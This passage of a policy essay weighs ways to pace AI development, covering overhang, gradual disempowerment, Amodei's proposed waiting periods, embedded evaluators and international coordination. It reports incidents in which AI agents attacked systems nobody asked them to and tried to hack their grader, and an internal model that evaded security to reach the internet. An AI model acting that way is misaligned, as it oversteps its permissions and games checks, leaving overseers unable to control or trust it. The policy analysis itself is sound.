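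Even 6 million deaths could be an overestimate. If regulators already have a queue of promising drugs to assess, as Amodei fears they soon will, delaying AI by a year might not delay any treatment. A government could also slow the most general systems and leave specialized medical AI alone. But 6 million deaths would still be a very large loss if nobody learned anything about safety during that year, so supporters of delay need to say what they expect to achieve in that time.

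The forgone income is easier to accept. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that halving the speed of invention would have reduced Americans' welfare by less than half a percent. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, summarizes work by the economist Chad Jones, who found that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, because extra money is worth less and less to people who are already rich. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, since longer lives directly offset the risk of dying. Medicine is therefore a stronger argument for speed than economic growth.

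### Does a pause store up a jump?

A pause could also make AI progress more abrupt. If developers stop training larger systems while chips get cheaper and researchers keep having ideas, they could use several years of improvements at once when the pause ends. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that people would have had no chance to learn from weaker systems during the pause.

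The backlog model shows when this would matter. In its small, slow case, the change lasts 20 years and the backlog peaks at 43. If a ten-year pause begins after year 5 and progress then resumes at its old pace, the peak is slightly lower, at about 40. If developers instead make up all the lost progress in a single year after the pause, the peak is about 59. A system that breaks at a backlog of 50 would survive steady progress, with or without the pause, but not the pause followed by a jump.

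History offers little evidence that such jumps happen. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady rise, a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match is the land speed record. But AI could be different, according to the research group AI Impacts, because most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause. AI's bottleneck may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper.

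OpenAI may have had a small overhang of its own, if gw is right that the sudden fall in its pretraining loss was a catch-up. But broader measures of capability show no matching jump.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that a pause would hold back more than training. Companies that couldn't train larger systems would buy fewer chips, build fewer factories and data centers, and hire fewer researchers, so less would accumulate. A commenter on the post calculated that a billion dollars might still buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, assuming a new generation of chips every year, each four times as good as the last. If a generation took two years, the figure would be 8. Neither figure accounts for chipmakers investing less because their largest customers had stopped buying.

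AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that the size of an overhang doesn't matter as long as a limit on training stays in force and nobody can evade it. The danger comes from lifting the limit suddenly. A government could reduce that danger by raising the limit in steps, or by slowing progress throughout instead of stopping it for a while. Overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a long, complete pause with an abrupt end than to pacing in general.

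### Could people lose control slowly?

Some harms might occur at any speed of AI change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and shop, but mainly because these institutions need people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If AI does the work, earns the profits that governments tax and staffs the security forces, institutions can neglect people and still thrive. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue,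 which tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

Each loss of influence makes the next one easier. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, which weakens people's ability to resist through politics or culture. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people rely entirely on a government that no longer needs them, instead of on employers.

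Kulveit and colleagues expect that prosperity could hide the change. Output might grow quickly, crime might fall and public services might improve while people had less and less say in any of it. Speed matters at one point in their argument, where AI may spread faster than regulators can adapt, leaving it outside the rules and taxes that apply to human workers. But the main harm comes from the size of the change, because people the economy no longer needs are in the same position whether the change took ten years or a hundred.

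Slower change could make the loss harder to notice, depending on what people compare each new level with. Suppose the share of important decisions made by people falls from 90% to 30%, and a yearly survey can reliably detect any change of more than 3 percentage points. If the fall takes 6 years, the share drops by 10 points a year and the first survey detects it. If it takes 60 years, the share drops by 1 point a year, and anyone who compares each survey only with the previous one will never notice. Someone who compares each survey with the original 90% will notice after four years, when the share has dropped by only 4 points. Slow change hides the harm from people who get used to each new level, but it gives more warning to those who keep a fixed baseline.

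Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could provide such a baseline, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and the proportion of popular culture that people still create. But measuring a loss doesn't stop it, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for leaving out mechanisms, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. *Gradual Disempowerment* does describe incentives that would push people out of each part of society. But it doesn't establish how strong those incentives are compared with the forces that oppose them, or how much influence people could lose before they could no longer win it back. Without knowing these things, it is hard to tell a permanent loss from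 one that voters would eventually reverse.

The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions built while a government depends on its citizens can last after some of that dependence is gone, although Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A slower transition would give other countries more years to build such institutions while their governments still depended on their citizens.

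## How could the pace of AI be set, and would it work?

To slow the pace of AI, developers can put off building stronger systems, companies or governments can delay their release, and regulators can limit how quickly people start using them. Any such plan has to match the harm it is meant to reduce. Its supporters need to explain what people would do with the extra time and how anyone would know whether companies were complying.

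### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. The signers wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

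Amodei (2026) now wants AI to slow down, but writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He argues that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to using a six-month pause for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, but a weaker objection to using it to write rules. Lawmakers would not have got far in six months, though, since even California's SB 53 took longer to pass.

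Other proposals tied the pause to evidence instead of a date. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pause certain work, and that other developers be told and pause too. They would resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. This avoids stopping harmless work, but it works only if the tests detect the danger. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. That statement had over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

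On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The count later passed 1,200. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not call for one now. According to the letter, as quoted by Reece (2026), the time would be used to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Building such tools commits nobody to using them, which probably made the letter easy to sign. Building them also leaves open who would decide to slow down, and when.

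### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet.

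Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

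Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all backed the call, but the laboratories had not settled how much to slow down or who would enforce it. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and its measures concern how carefully companies work, not how fast. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

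On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law based on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
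- A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
- The government would pace the frontier itself, by holding back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the public release of models and their training or use inside a company, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions.

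Anthropic has already adopted a weaker version of the wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later ones more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, to protect the models' files from theft and improve alignment. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier.

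OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. At any moment they would restrict the size of the change, but if they rose only as fast as people adapted, they would also restrict its speed. They resemble the cap in *Technology Speed Limits*, which a regulator revises as evidence comes in.

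In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) thinks OpenAI's principles amount to having no limits. That view is hard to dispute until OpenAI attaches numbers to them. Downes also notes that OpenAI cites perplexity, a measure based on pretraining loss, as a standard for progress. A limit based on perplexity could have missed the arrival of reasoning models, which barely affected pretraining loss.

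### How much time would a wait buy?

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days, because the company keeps doing research with its older model. Suppose that the older model makes research twice as fast as people could manage alone, and the new one makes it three times as fast. During the wait the company gives up only the difference between them, and once the wait ends the new model makes up for it quickly. The lasting delay is

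wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

which is 60 × (1 − 2/3), or 20 days. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule it is less than five days. If the new model made research six times as fast, the 60-day wait would cost 40 days. The rule therefore has its largest effect when a new model is a big step up, which is when people most need time to understand it.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a more detailed model to estimate the delays. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day version applied throughout this period, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. Postponing pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three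 days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gets a larger figure and is still appalled. He calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations of models would cause a total delay of 84 days, if no progress happened during the waits. He presents this assumption as generous, and the formula above shows how generous it is.

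The September essay expressed hope for an extra year or two. Lifland estimates that the legal wait would provide about two months of that before AI research is fully automated. The rest would have to come from a longer wait or from the government's power to hold models back, and the time added by that power would depend on how strictly officials used it.

The wait could still be useful for testing. Some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find, so a 60-day wait would be just about long enough and a 14-day wait far too short. Moving staff to safety work may also matter more than postponing the training run. In the backlog model, moving staff lowers r, because fewer people are making models more capable, and raises k if the new safety work succeeds.

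### Who would check?

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not which model its researchers were using on a given day. Checking whether a company has observed a waiting period therefore requires someone inside with access to its records. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent for his embedded evaluators.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in the banks, whereas a company can send away evaluators it has invited. Karpf adds that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's engineers earn will eventually want jobs there, and compares the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The November essay's proposal that Congress make embedded evaluators compulsory would meet part of this objection, but it would not settle who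 pays them or what they may publish. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show why publication rights matter.

The rule covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its model by 2% every week might never have to wait. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Regulators could prevent this by requiring that any model used to improve future ones be at least 90 days old.

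Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe, and a cap would slow research continuously. But it would also slow safety research unless the rules exempted it, and an exemption would give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work. Amodei's approach ties the delay more directly to the danger, but it requires officials to decide how safe a model is, and Lifland thinks this will lead to disputes that the science cannot yet resolve.

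### Delaying release

Governments have already delayed the release of AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers, after officials decided its capabilities were similar to those that had led to Anthropic's restrictions.

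These delays show that a government can act within weeks, using powers it already has. They provide less evidence about whether the extra time helped. Many organizations take longer than a few weeks to patch their software, so they would still have had patching to do when access returned. Tiered access can achieve more than a plain delay because some defenders use the model while attackers wait, as in Project Glasswing.

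Anthropic is also voluntarily holding back general releases of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. The delay has a clear purpose and an obvious condition for ending, and anyone can check whether a model is on sale.

A release delay doesn't slow invention, however, and could speed it up. A company that isn't serving a new model to millions of customers has more computing power free for research, and it can use the unreleased model in that research. The public would also see less of what the company's systems can do. Someone worried about losing control of AI inside a laboratory therefore has little reason to prefer a release delay on its own.

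### Slowing adoption

Measures that slow adoption can help workers before they are harmed. Lehr and Restrepo's temporary tax on automation is the best-developed example. Slower adoption gives people time to retire, save or move to other jobs, and the tax raises money that could pay for their retraining. Compliance is harder to check in practice than in their model. Geneva can count automated cashiers, but an accounting firm's AI subscription may help one employee work better and replace another, with no difference on the invoice.

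Sector rules avoid that problem by controlling a particular use. California can suspend a driverless taxi company's permits, and a hospital regulator can require tests before an AI system reads scans. Inspectors and licensing systems often exist already. Regulators should use the delay to find faults by first allowing the system in a small number of cars or hospitals. But if a rule keeps a useful system out for five years and nobody studies it in that time, people lose five years of benefits and are no better prepared.

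More places on retraining courses would raise the adaptation rate without slowing AI. Governments can check whether this works by following trainees into later jobs and comparing them with similar people who did not get a place. Past programs have had mixed results, so governments should do this before relying on retraining instead of delaying AI.

The table sets these measures beside the people they would help.

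| Measure | Who gains time | Who gains little | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a model helps build the next | Testers and safety researchers | Workers affected by existing models | Evaluators with access to company records |
| Delayed or tiered release | People who defend software or prepare for biological attacks | People supervising the model inside the company | See who can use the model |
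| Tax on automation | Workers in exposed jobs | Defenders, since attackers won't pay the tax | Tax records, if officials can define automation |
| Sector rules | Staff, customers and inspectors in that sector | People harmed by uses outside it | Permits and inspections |

A proposal that slows invention fails when the harm comes from adoption. Many workers, such as medical secretaries, still use AI far less than they could. Even if no one ever built a stronger model, employers could spend years handing over work that today's models can do. Two extra months before the next breakthrough wouldn't help many displaced workers either. At Lehr and Restrepo's rate of 2.7% a year, fewer than one in 200 would move into another occupation in that time. Slower invention would also do little for courts, because the people filing their own lawsuits already have chatbots.

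A tax on adoption can't be relied on to prevent an accident inside a laboratory, because an AI company could pay the tax on every clerk it replaced and still train a model that it couldn't control.

### Would the rules mostly help Anthropic?

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. A new competitor may not be able to afford the teams of auditors and lawyers that a large company can. Sacks had earlier accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses.

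In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. These exemptions address the complaint about the cost of compliance, but they don't stop a leading company from influencing what counts as dangerous or which tests its rivals must pass.

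Karpf's criticism is broader. He believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to commercial ambition, and that the industry should not design its own regulation. He notes that Anthropic wants the government to require practices the company already follows, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* made a similar point about timing in June, when Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown days after filing confidentially for its share sale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay.

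The share price is poor evidence of a motive, because investors could have welcomed the news for many reasons. Some of Anthropic's steps also put it at a disadvantage. It has held back products, and Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's estimate suggests that the delay sacrifices little capability, and Anthropic chose the length itself. A better test of its intentions would be whether it supports rules it would not have chosen, such as a cap on its computing power or evaluators the government appoints and pays.

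The motive matters less for judging the law, because a compulsory wait would do the same good or harm whoever proposed it. Karpf's question about who should decide is harder to dismiss, because Amodei's plan gives officials a lot of discretion. An agency would judge which models are much more capable and when to lengthen the wait. If it relied on the companies for its staff and measurements, the companies could end up setting their own pace.

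### Going first

Sacks also asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). A company doesn't need permission to slow down on its own. But each company might want them all to slow down and still be afraid to do so alone, which *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. They could solve this by agreeing to slow down together, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. In the September essay, Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

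Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, even if its rivals do not. The resulting delay would depend on how far behind the nearest rival is. If the leader stops and the next company is four months behind, the most advanced AI arrives at most four months later than it otherwise would have, assuming that the rival keeps its pace. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was four or five months behind Anthropic at hacking in the spring of 2026. With a gap of that size, stopping alone could delay the frontier about as much as Lifland expects the legal wait to delay the automation of white-collar work. Stopping alone would therefore be of some use, although people sometimes say otherwise. But the company would give up its lead and much of its influence, and it could use that lead to delay the frontier only once.

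In September, OpenAI voluntarily delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A company can choose to pause after a frightening incident, but waiting for one is a risky way to set the pace.

### China and open-weight models

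Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is a strong argument against an American pause longer than the American lead, but a weaker one against a two-month delay if the lead is longer than two months.

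Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and rejects a general pause partly for this reason. He wants to lengthen the lead over China by restricting its access to chips, then use some of that lead for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says he supports three bills on chip controls. He also wants safety talks with China, and welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

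Lifland doubts this is enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. The United States might manage much of a one- or two-year slowdown by itself, but a ten-year slowdown would require an international agreement.

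Enforcing an agreement would be easier while advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialized chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that these chips come from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. Governments could track chip sales and inspect the largest data centers. For the reasons Toner gives, this leverage is better suited to slowing frontier development than to stopping older capabilities from spreading.

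Models that anyone can download also weaken release controls. If a Chinese company publishes a model that matches one held back in the United States, attackers can use the Chinese model instead, so the American restriction delays them only until it is published. Foreign models weaken rules on adoption less, because a hospital in Ohio has to follow American medical rules whether its software runs on an American model or a Chinese one. Exporters are a partial exception, because under a tax on automation they could lose customers to foreign competitors that do not pay it.

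### Ending a delay

A fixed wait ends on a set date, so companies can plan around it and nobody has to prove that a model is safe before work resumes. But the wait can expire before anyone has understood the model, unless an agency extends it. A delay that lasts until developers prove safety could go on indefinitely if no proof satisfies the regulator, or end early if political pressure lowers the standard.

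Breaking a long delay is also more dangerous, because an overhang could let whoever breaks the agreement first advance very quickly. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* attributes almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to such sudden jumps. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers how other countries might stop a defector by destroying its computing equipment. The plan could fail if they took even a few days to act, and the defector might have disabled the chips' shutdown mechanisms in advance or sent troops to guard its data centers. As a precaution, the essay suggests keeping a country's military away from its own data centers.

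No government has come close to accepting terms like these. A 60-day delay would not need them, but they are among the requirements for a delay lasting years, at least if computing power keeps growing. Governments could reduce those requirements by also limiting that growth.
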